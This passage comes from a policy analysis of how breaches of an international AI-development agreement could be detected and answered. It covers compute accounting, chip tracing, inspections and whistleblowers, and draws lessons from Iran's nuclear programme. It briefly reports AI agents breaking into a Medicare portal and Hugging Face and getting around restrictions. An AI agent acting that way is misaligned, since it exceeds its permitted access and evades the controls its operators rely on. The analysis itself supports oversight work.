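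Progress also comes in jumps. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the average rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 scale. A 7.2-fold jump would immediately cut a 24-month breakout to just over three months, so quarterly inspections would no longer be enough. Steady progress would give the parties time to see the limit weakening and negotiate, but after a jump they might not know about the problem until somebody had exploited it.

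A lower limit also applies only to new training runs. Models trained under the old limit would remain in use, and a party that wanted to break out could fine-tune one of them. Lowering the limit is therefore too late if the parties do it because they have discovered that existing models are too dangerous.

### Restricting research

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The MIRI draft would prohibit research that makes general AI systems more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their proposal but consider it necessary.

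To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If a government recruited many of the best ones for a secret project, their absence elsewhere would be conspicuous. Approved training runs would have to use methods from a list, and a new method in one of them would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. The list would also prevent developers from using approved runs to test new ideas at scale. The draft cites existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

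Nuclear research usually needs materials and facilities that inspectors can find, but a few people with one machine could do forbidden algorithmic research. By Barnett's count, half of the innovations in his catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. Researchers can also move to a country that doesn't cooperate. And a state that refuses to admit inspectors to its military data centres may also refuse to show them its classified research, even if it has nothing to hide. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, governments have mostly avoided monitoring algorithmic research because of political and practical difficulties, including concerns about innovation and their ability to oversee the research.

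Plan A relies more on incentives. Its two governments would directly limit how fast companies improve their algorithms, and total transparency would remove much of the reward for breaking the limit, since competitors could copy any improvement at once. The AI Futures Project also treats the limit as the plan's main protection against leaks, because a covert project can't steal a method that nobody has developed. But a covert project would still have an incentive to break the limit, because it publishes nothing and can use everyone else's work.

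A partial ban would still help. If restrictions cut the rate of algorithmic progress from 6x a year to 1.5x, the shelf life in the earlier example would rise from nine months to more than three years. Scher and colleagues do not estimate how much their restrictions would slow progress, and there is little to base an estimate on. The restrictions would also work only as long as the research needed human researchers. If a party already had AI systems that could do the research, interviewing scientists would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips on which those systems run, including clusters far too small to train them.

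## How soon would a hidden AI project be noticed?

A party could break an AI agreement by a dash at a declared data centre or a sneak-out at a hidden one. Inspectors have to work out what the chips at a declared data centre are doing, but they have to find a hidden one first. These two jobs need different tools, and the likely detection delay also differs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into two parts. At declared sites, inspectors would confirm that a developer trained a model the way it claims, that the model has the properties the rules require, and that the operator has listed every large user. They would also have to confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

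Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually do all this in six largely independent ways: security features built into AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but the technical ones need a lot of research, and until that research is done a determined state could probably get around them.

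### Misuse of a declared data centre

Compute accounting compares the chip-hours a data centre could have delivered with the chip-hours its operator reports. Suppose an operator declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and gives inspectors a list of the jobs it ran in a 30-day month. The chips could have delivered 72 million chip-hours. If the listed jobs add up to only 60 million, the chips spent the other 12 million either idle or on unlisted work. Power meters can help distinguish the two, because busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones.

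The margin of error limits what inspectors can detect. If they can account for 95% of the chips' time, the missing 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips working all month, which could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six days. Post-training DeepSeek-R1 would take only 0.2% of this data centre's monthly chip time, which almost any margin of error would hide. Baker and colleagues aim only to verify uses of thousands of chips over several months, which fits a new frontier training run much better than fine-tuning.

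Inspectors also need to know how long each declared job should have taken. Published guesses at how efficiently large runs use their chips differ by a factor of two or more, so a job that seems too slow could come from an honest operator or a dishonest one. RAND's list of open research problems includes better models of how long a job should take and how much power it should draw.

A more direct check is to do some of the work again. A device on the network would record what goes into and out of the chips, the operator would declare which program produced each output, and inspectors would re-run a random sample on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If they re-run a fraction f of the jobs and n of the jobs are false, the chance that they pick at least one false job is

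1 − (1 − f)^n

If inspectors re-run a sample of one job in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of exposing an operator that falsified 1,000 jobs and a 95% chance if it falsified 3,000. A training run disguised as ordinary chatbot use would involve many more. If it used a trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), it would fill a million conversations even if each were a million tokens long, and inspectors would sample about a thousand of them. The delay in noticing the run would then depend mostly on how quickly inspectors can re-run jobs, which might take hours or days.

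Re-running jobs to check an operator's records works only if the operator commits to those records before it knows which jobs the inspectors will pick, and if no traffic bypasses the recording devices. Even then, re-running a job proves only that the operator described it truthfully. Someone still has to decide whether the program is training a model, and a state could try to write the program to hide this. Suitable recording devices and trusted clusters also don't exist yet. Researchers would have to design them and show that they withstand attempts to deceive them.

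Chips could also keep the records. Many AI chips already have security features that check whether a machine started with approved software or keep data encrypted during processing. A more advanced version would sign a log of everything the chip does, which inspectors could read within minutes. Baker and colleagues think this would ultimately leave the smallest margin of error of any method, and a chip that can detect a forbidden run could in principle also block it. But each government would have to trust that the manufacturer, probably in a rival's territory, had not built in a secret way around the log. Owners might also have to replace their existing insecure chips.

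Verification hardware still has to be developed, which is a bigger obstacle than its cost. Rodriguez and Cox, in their introduction to a podcast episode about Plan A, put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and estimate that the hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 list of proposals for the US government, still recommend that the government speed up technology for verifying agreements between distrustful parties. If an agreement came into force next month, inspectors would have to rely on the operators' own logs, documents, interviews and visits. With visits alone, a violation could go unnoticed for the whole interval between inspections.

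Even the owner of a data centre may be slow to learn what its models have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. The case involved no treaty violation or hidden training run, so it is only a modest indication of how long detection might take, and a dedicated monitoring system might have been faster. But OpenAI had far better access to its own records than a foreign inspector would have, and it still took about two months to find out and about another month to report it, which is longer than most of the breakout times estimated earlier.

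### Counting chips

Governments would probably start looking for a hidden project by tracing the supply of chips, because only a few companies make them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about a quarter. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the two governments would find the rest. Manufacturers would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the sales. Most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments would trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would trace 98.5% of existing chips.

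American export controls are a rough test of how well such tracing works when buyers don't cooperate. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world total. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled chips had left no public trace by the time of the estimate, several months after the last of them arrived and some years after the first.

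The US government has more information than the public, but it has also been slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, on suspicion that it was helping Chinese buyers get restricted chips. American officials interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. Trade records cited by the Financial Times show that its Malaysian subsidiary imported about $4.6 billion of goods from an American server supplier between December 2024 and December 2025. Nearly all of these imports came after the investigation began.

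At the earlier estimate of about $30,000 per H100, $4.6 billion would pay for about 150,000 chips, though the figure includes all goods and doesn't show that any chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says* reports that the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed the investigation only on 17 November 2026. Five days later Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, acknowledged that some chips "have ended up in places that they should not", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China*, but he did not identify the chips. Officials in this case suspected something was wrong within months, but there was still no public proof after two years.

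Published models can also show which type of chip was used to train them. Unemployment Labs, a research group led by a former OpenAI employee, found that the random numbers a developer uses to initialise a model carry a pattern that depends on the type of chip, and that traces of this pattern survive training. The group used the pattern to identify the chips behind 24 models whose developers had disclosed them, and was right each time. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the group then found the pattern of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. It estimated that five training runs together needed about 12,000 of these chips, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000.

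This kind of evidence is available only after the developer publishes the weights, and a covert project would have no reason to publish them. It also can't show whether the same chips were used for the rest of the training, or where the chips were, since the companies may have rented them abroad. Not knowing the location would matter less under an agreement that banned the training run wherever it took place.

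Estimates of AI computing power made from outside leave large errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its estimate of the world total, which was about 1 million H100-equivalents (5%) too high because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category. Governments with access to company accounts would make more accurate estimates. Still, 1 million H100-equivalents could finish a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in about two weeks.

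### Power, satellites and visits

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. An H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The table applies this figure to hidden clusters of different sizes. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing.

| Hidden cluster | Power | Time for a run on the scale of Grok 4 |
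|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100s | 700 megawatts, like a large power station | 29 days |
| 200,000 H100s | 280 megawatts | 72 days |
| 20,000 H100s | 28 megawatts, like a big factory | 24 months |
| 16 H100s | 22 kilowatts, like a few electric cooking hobs | Not practical |

Outsiders can already estimate the size of some foreign data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. If a project has to build a new site, satellites might give warning before training starts, since construction takes months even at xAI's pace. They would give much less warning if a violator put chips into an existing industrial building with its own power supply, or divided them between many such buildings. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open-source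 information less robust than the six main verification mechanisms, but useful as supplements to them.

Once a hidden project is suspected, inspectors have to visit the site. The JCPOA allowed a 24-day delay, which was tolerable because enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards. Chips leave no such residue, and a state could remove 20,000 of them by lorry within 24 days. Inspectors would then find a building with unusually high power and cooling capacity, which would be suspicious but would prove little. An AI agreement would therefore need faster access, probably within days.

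Inspectors could also check chips' locations remotely. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 km from the server. Detection would take about as long as the interval between messages, and a chip's failure to answer would itself be evidence of a possible problem. But chips also stop answering when they break or their owner loses its network connection, so inspectors would have to follow up many innocent cases. The scheme would also miss chips made without the feature. A state that manufactures its own chips could leave it out unless inspectors also watched the factories.

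### Whistleblowers and spies

People can reveal a violation at any kind of site without new technology. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as simple and ready for use, but say the programmes' effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

Suppose a covert project employs 500 people and each has a 0.2% chance per year of telling a foreign government. If they decide independently, the expected number of leaks is one a year, and the chance of at least one is 63% in the first year and 14% during an eight-week breakout. With 50 people, the average wait for a leak is ten years. These figures overstate the chance of a leak because a government would choose loyal people, watch them, and keep their families within reach. Colleagues also influence each other, so their decisions aren't fully independent.

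Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a project that needs long preparation. A government that wants to train in secret has to divert chips, build or convert a site and recruit specialists, perhaps over two or three years, and any of the people involved could talk. With 500 people and the same chance per person, there is a 95% chance that at least one would talk within three years. Interviews could also expose the project, though inspectors can't yet reliably tell when somebody is lying. Plan A expects better lie detectors by 2040, and partly for this reason it says that governments could then be very confident that no covert project exists. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such technology.

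Spy agencies have a mixed record of finding hidden programmes. Western agencies found Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow before either was ready to produce material for a bomb, but they missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. Agencies may also keep a discovery secret. When the United States, Britain and France exposed Fordow in 2009, American officials said that they had known about the site for several years. A government may prefer to wait in order to protect its source, so other parties to an agreement can learn of a site much later than the country whose spies found it.

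The next table brings the methods together. The delays are rough inferences from the cases and calculations above, not measurements.

| Method | Where it helps | Available today? | Likely detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and sales records | Hidden sites | Yes, with large gaps | Months to years |
| Satellites and power data | Large hidden sites | Yes | Negative for new construction, unlimited for small sites |
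| Visits to declared sites | Declared sites | Yes | Up to one inspection interval |
| Visits to suspect sites | Hidden sites | Yes, if the agreement grants access | Days to weeks after a suspicion |
| Workload records with re-running | Declared sites | Logs exist, but tamper-proof records need development | Hours to days |
| Logs signed by chips | Declared sites | Basic features exist, the rest needs development | Minutes to days |
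| Location reports by chips | Diverted chips | Needs development and wide adoption | Days, plus follow-up |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Both | Yes | Unpredictable, often over a year |
| Espionage | Both | Yes | Unpredictable, from months to many years |

The methods fast enough to detect a breakout of a few weeks mostly work at declared sites, and they still need development. The methods available today take months or years and depend on luck. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on violators needing a long time to prepare, so that slow methods could still detect them.

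### How much computing power could stay hidden?

Plan A estimates that a government could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) to a covert project without leaving unambiguous evidence. A project of that size could still leave ambiguous evidence, and the other side might strongly suspect it.

This range is easy to confuse with two similar figures. If investigators traced 98.5% of chips, one government would not necessarily hold the missing 1.5%, since small companies, universities and smugglers probably hold many of them. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, but that figure describes where the chips are now, before anybody has a reason to move them.

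Three other figures are used for the size of a covert project: 0.5% of world computing power, 500,000 H100-equivalents and 1.5 million H100-equivalents. They may differ mostly because they assume different totals for computing power. Plan A's scenario assumes a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research and development. The project then has 0.25% of all computing power and 0.5% of what is used for research and development. A project with 1.5 million would have 0.75% of the world's stock in 2029, or 0.5% once that stock had grown to 300 million. All these shares fall within the range of 0.1% to 1.4%.

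The table shows how much the answer changes with the date. The 2025 stock follows from Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the total. The last column uses the run-time formula and assumes 2025 training methods.

| Share of world stock | End of 2025 (22 million) | Start of 2029 (200 million) | Grok 4-scale run with the 2029 amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 200,000 | 72 days |
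| 0.25% | 55,000 | 500,000 | 29 days |
| 0.75% | 165,000 | 1.5 million | 10 days |
| 1.4% | 308,000 | 2.8 million | 5 days |

The same percentage of chips therefore gives a violator about nine times as many in 2029 as in 2025. At the low end of the range, a training run like Grok 4's would have taken almost two years in 2025 but would take ten weeks in 2029, and less if training methods keep improving.

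Estimates of chip smuggling can be used to check Plan A's estimate. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which was 6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the agreement had begun then, this uncertainty alone would have been several times larger than the top of Plan A's range. By 2029 the same number of chips would be about 0.65% of the stock, well within that range. Plan A's estimate is therefore plausible if governments count new chips carefully from now on, but too optimistic if smuggling grows in step with production, as it might without an agreement.

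The case for Plan A is that a covert project of this size, though possible, would not catch up with everyone else. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier under total research transparency. Some readers doubted that a covert project able to read everyone's research would take until the 2040s to reach superintelligence, when an open race would get there in 2031. The authors replied that computing power drives most progress, and that the covert project has about 1/200 of the computing power the rest of the world uses for AI research. They also think that others would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, though they are less sure of this.

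The reply works if the danger is a decisive lead, but a covert project could reach a fixed level of dangerous capability while still far behind. It could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a month. Plan A can accept this because it expects the public models, and the defences built with them, to be much stronger by then. The MIRI draft agreement would ban training runs at a small fraction of that scale, so under that agreement a hidden project with even 1% of Plan A's 500,000 H100-equivalents would be a serious failure.

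Another objection is that a covert project could make a sudden breakthrough. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether the analysis allowed for such a project developing a more brain-like design and scaling it up to superintelligence. The reply was that large, sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare, and that the plan gives no particular reason to expect more of them. The history of the transformer partly supports this, since most of its benefit appeared only at large scale. But a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have plenty of scale by 2025 standards, and ten years to look for a better design. If the chance of a breakthrough were only 2% a year, it would still add up to about 18% over ten years.

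Other critics would prefer to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, so that a covert project could not get new ones. A defender of Plan A replied that this could make hidden chips more dangerous. A project with 100,000 chips gains little if everyone else has millions, but it could gain a lot if everyone else has given up their chips. A stricter agreement would thus need better detection, because a smaller hidden stock would be enough to undermine it.

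*Additional research for Plan A* reports that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. The team thinks more work could improve the analysis a lot, and expects it to identify new ways to prevent, deter or detect a covert project.

### Why states limit what inspectors may see

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American security journal, each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The visits would have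 provided assurance but also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

In a 2020 study of why arms control is so rare, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may help it win a later war. If the necessary inspections would reveal too much, the rival will refuse them, and both sides will keep arming even though both would prefer the agreement. The problem is worst when satellites and other methods that need no permission are not enough, and when inspectors would have to enter buildings where forbidden and permitted work take place side by side.

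Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles with biotechnology to show how this depends on the weapon. A missile silo is large, stationary and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a building full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. An article in War on the Rocks places AI between the two. A cluster with thousands of chips is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve customers and a military programme on the same day. A monitor checking that a run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

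The need to protect laboratories' secrets limits how quickly inspectors can detect a violation. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals little about a laboratory, but inspectors who receive only that total can't learn of a twelve-day violation until the month is over. Hourly readings might reveal it the next day, but they would also show when the laboratory starts and stops its experiments, how often its machines fail and probably when its next model will be ready. Governments will therefore limit how much of this data they share, even if they are complying.

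Engineers can reduce the conflict by separating the answer from the data behind it. The War on the Rocks article calls this "filterability". The inspected state would be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore what they shouldn't see. One such method is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets an operator prove that a declared program produced a given output without revealing the model. These proofs still take a lot of computing power. In one informal test with tiny models, the proof took over a million times longer than the computation itself. At that rate, an operator that spent 0.1% of its computing power on proofs could cover only one token in a billion, though that would still mean about a thousand checks on a disguised run of a trillion tokens. Nobody has shown that this works for full-size models, and War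 on the Rocks says it is conjecture that such filtering could hold against a hostile state.

Better technology does not necessarily help, according to the same article, because the problems make each other worse. AI that detects a hidden training run in power readings and satellite images can use the same data to infer a laboratory's schedule. A state must also worry about what its rival will learn from stored data with better software in five years. If it responds by sharing less, inspectors are less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. This argument about incentives has not been tested in a real agreement, but the 1963 negotiations and the failed protocol on biological weapons both fit it.

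The article considers an agreement less strict than a cap. Both countries would declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them, but neither would have to stop its runs. This could suit two states that each fear being surprised more than they value surprising the other. A country that expected a decisive and lasting advantage from a secret lead would have little reason to join, yet its breakout is the one other countries would most want to notice.

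Monitoring equipment of any kind usually detects anomalies that somebody has to interpret. If meters at a declared site show 3% more power use than the declared jobs explain, the cause could be faulty sensors, an inefficient cooling system, a secret but permitted military project or a forbidden training run. If it is the military project, the operator may be unable to prove that without revealing the project. Officials then have to decide whether to ask for access and how much doubt to tolerate. Agencies may well disagree, as they have about Megaspeed's chips and did in 1963 about earthquakes.

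For this reason War on the Rocks proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. They could, for example, treat an unexplained gap of more than 5% that lasts a week as grounds for a visit within two days. Such a rule would shorten the argument, but a party with 100,000 chips could still hide almost 5,000 of them by staying just below 5%.

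## What can other parties do once they are warned?

In January 1961, while the nuclear powers were negotiating a test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", that the arms control debate focused too much on catching violators. A government that expects to be caught may cheat anyway, he wrote, "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

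In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study, Iklé considered four possible consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation to what it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), he expected world opinion to have little effect because people would forget the violation too quickly. He expected sanctions to restrain cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and thought the injured country might drop them if they interfered with policies it cared about more.

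Restoring the earlier situation does not penalise the cheat. A country that secretly tests a banned weapon gets ahead if nobody notices, and if its rival finds out and tests too, it is no worse off than if there had never been a ban. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inspection game, the violator's loss from discovery, L, is then zero, so the threshold G/(G + L) rises to 100% and even very good inspectors could not deter cheating. Iklé concluded that a violator must expect to end up worse off, and that the injured countries would have to accept higher defence spending and a more dangerous competition to ensure this.

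Roberts found few cases in the following forty years in which other countries had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. A partial exception is the Krasnoyarsk radar, one of four cases in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. In 1983, American satellites spotted this Soviet radar at a site that the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely wait those six years because the radar never went into operation.

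### Confirming, deciding and acting

Response time has three parts:

response time = time to confirm the evidence + time to decide on an answer + time for the answer to take effect

Confirming a violation can take longest when one government has to convince others. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. According to Roberts, the administration's failure to prove this led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence. He also says some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to impose penalties. Evidence of a forbidden training run could be even harder to present, since it might be a power reading that only specialists can interpret, or a report from a spy whom the accusing government wants to protect.

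How quickly governments decide depends partly on who feels threatened. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. Under an agreement between two countries, the injured government doesn't need a coalition to respond, but it has to decide alone whether to abandon an agreement it may still want.

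Suppose a breakout takes eight weeks and monitors notice it after one. If the other side needs two weeks to confirm the evidence, three to decide and two to act, its response takes effect just as the breakout ends. Cutting the decision to one week would leave two weeks to spare. The other side could save time by preparing its response while analysts are still checking the evidence, or by deciding in advance how to respond to each type of violation, but both raise the risk of acting on a false alarm.

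### Iran after 2018

The JCPOA was meant to give other countries about a year to respond if Iran raced to build a bomb. But the deal was a set of political commitments, not a ratified treaty, so Donald Trump could withdraw the United States by announcement, which he did on 8 May 2018. By 5 November, according to The Iran Primer's *Timeline*, the United States had reimposed the sanctions lifted under the deal. From July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits.

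Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* puts Iran's breakout time at 3.8 months in late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Its estimate for January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect, was 12.4 months. This comparison overstates the fall because the 2016 estimate assumes that Iran would leave about 1,000 of its more powerful IR-2m centrifuges in storage, while the 2020 estimate assumes that it would reinstall them. When both estimates include these centrifuges, breakout time falls from seven or eight months to 3.8.

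The main cause was the stock of low-enriched uranium, which had grown from 300 kg to about 1,510 kg. More than half of it was enriched to as much as 4.5%. About 900 kg at that level is enough for one bomb, so Iran no longer had to start partly from natural uranium. Albright and Burkhard also estimated that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, supplied with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere, would need 3.1 months, though nobody outside Iran knew whether it had that many IR-2ms.

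Iran's breakout time kept falling. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports American estimates of as little as one week in March 2022 and "probably less than one week" in May 2025. By March 2022, breakout took less time than any diplomatic response.

| Response | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American claim to have restored UN sanctions | September 2020 | The other powers opposed it, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021 |
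| Talks on restoring the deal | April 2021 to June 2022 | Eight rounds and a further meeting in Doha, with no agreement |
| New US–Iranian talks | From 12 April 2025 | Israel attacked Iran on 13 June |
| Israeli and American bombing | 12 days in June 2025 | The bombs destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, and inspectors lost access |
| European move to restore UN sanctions | Late August to 28 September 2025 | Sanctions returned, but talks stalled |
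| War, ceasefire and memorandum | February to June 2026 | The memorandum soon unravelled |

Other countries had warning. The United States had left the nuclear deal openly, and inspectors measured Iran's stock as it grew. But the governments disagreed about what had gone wrong. Washington wanted a broader deal that also covered missiles and Iran's support for armed groups. The Europeans wanted to save the old one, and Iran wanted the economic benefits it had been promised. Britain, France and Germany could restore the UN sanctions within about a month, but they did not decide to do so until more than six years after the first breaches. Even then, Davenport (2025), in *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed*, found neither Washington nor Tehran willing to take the first step towards talks, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

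Iran never made the dash that breakout time measures, and building a weapon would have taken it much longer than a week. The Arms Control Association thought Iran could probably have built warheads within six months, and American intelligence put the total at nine months. Other countries therefore had more time to respond than "less than one week" suggests, provided they could still find the material after Iran had enriched it.

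Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 although nobody had caught it building a bomb. The United States publicly assessed that year that Iran was not building one, and the IAEA's director general later said that the agency had no information in June 2025 of a structured weapons programme. Israel argued that Iran was too close to having a bomb. When breakout is much faster than the response, a government that doubts it could react in time may attack before there is any violation to detect.

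The bombing of Iran changed the estimated time to a weapon less than its scale might suggest. The estimate rose from nine months to a year after the June 2025 strikes and did not change after the 2026 war, according to *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026). American and Israeli analysts also disagreed about the damage, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

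The attack also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran's stock included about 441 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to it. American and Iranian officials say that Iran has not resumed enrichment, and the stock may well be under rubble. But inspectors cannot check, so nobody outside Iran can calculate the breakout time with any confidence.

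Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors had visited only one Iranian site in the previous quarter, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The June 2026 memorandum had seemed to offer a solution. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft in which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. The memorandum broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 1 December Qatar was still trying to revive the talks, while the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports.

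The Iran nuclear deal is an imperfect test of whether a year's warning is enough, because the United States, the country with the most power to respond, had left the deal. Even a US return would not have restored the full year of warning, since Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges. Similarly, a party that left an AI agreement for two years and then returned would keep any better training methods it had discovered.

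### Resuming development

If one party to a pause in AI development cheats or leaves, the others can resume their own programmes. Events in the summer of 2026 give some evidence of how quickly a halted programme restarts. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported on 18 August that this pause had lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

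These companies had kept their chips, staff and model weights, had stopped only part of their work, and could restart without anyone's permission. A few weeks is therefore close to the best case. In late September, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI paused much more of the work on its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A developer that stopped because its models were dangerous has to solve the problem or accept the danger before it can restart.

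A country coming out of a pause of several years would face further delays. Its companies would have moved their chips to other work, and some of their researchers would have left. If the agreement had also restricted research, as the MIRI draft would, nobody would have recent experience of large training runs. The government might need new legislation, and it would have to persuade a public it had told for years that such systems were too dangerous to build.

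Nuclear testing roughly illustrates the difference. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. After secret preparations, the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests within about two months. The United States responded with an underground test two weeks later, but did not resume atmospheric testing until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet restart.

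In Gan's illustration, a rival that starts to cheat a year into a pause catches up with the leader in 8.6 months. If the leader can restart in two weeks, it has about eight months to notice the cheating. If restarting takes as long as the American return to atmospheric testing did, it has less than a month. This assumes that restarting lets the leader stay ahead and that the rival believes the leader would restart. Restarting is also only a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, so a rival that has already gained a few months keeps them unless the leader can move faster.

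### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

Sanctions can make a violator worse off than it was before it cheated, but they take time to hurt. The sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018 took six months to come fully into force, and Iran responded by accelerating its programme. A state that expects an AI system to bring it a large military or economic advantage may accept the sanctions.

Cutting off a violator's chip supply limits its capability more directly, but does not affect the chips it already has. Plan A projects that the world's stock of AI chips will be growing roughly twofold a year in 2029. Suppose a violator imports all its chips and its stock would otherwise double each year. Eight weeks into a cut-off, it would have about 10% fewer chips than without the cut-off, and after a year it would have half as many. An eight-week training run on chips already installed would still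 finish on time.

Rented chips are an exception, because a foreign data centre operator can close a customer's account within a day. Governments already have legal powers of this kind, which the US Commerce Department used in November 2026 to restrict remote access. A state that trains its models abroad is therefore much more exposed than one with its own data centres. China also makes some of its own chips, but a cut-off would still limit how many copies of a finished model it could run and how quickly it could train the next one.

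The table compares the main responses to a violation. The times are rough inferences from these cases and exclude the time needed to confirm the evidence.

| Answer | Time to take effect | Effect on the violator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
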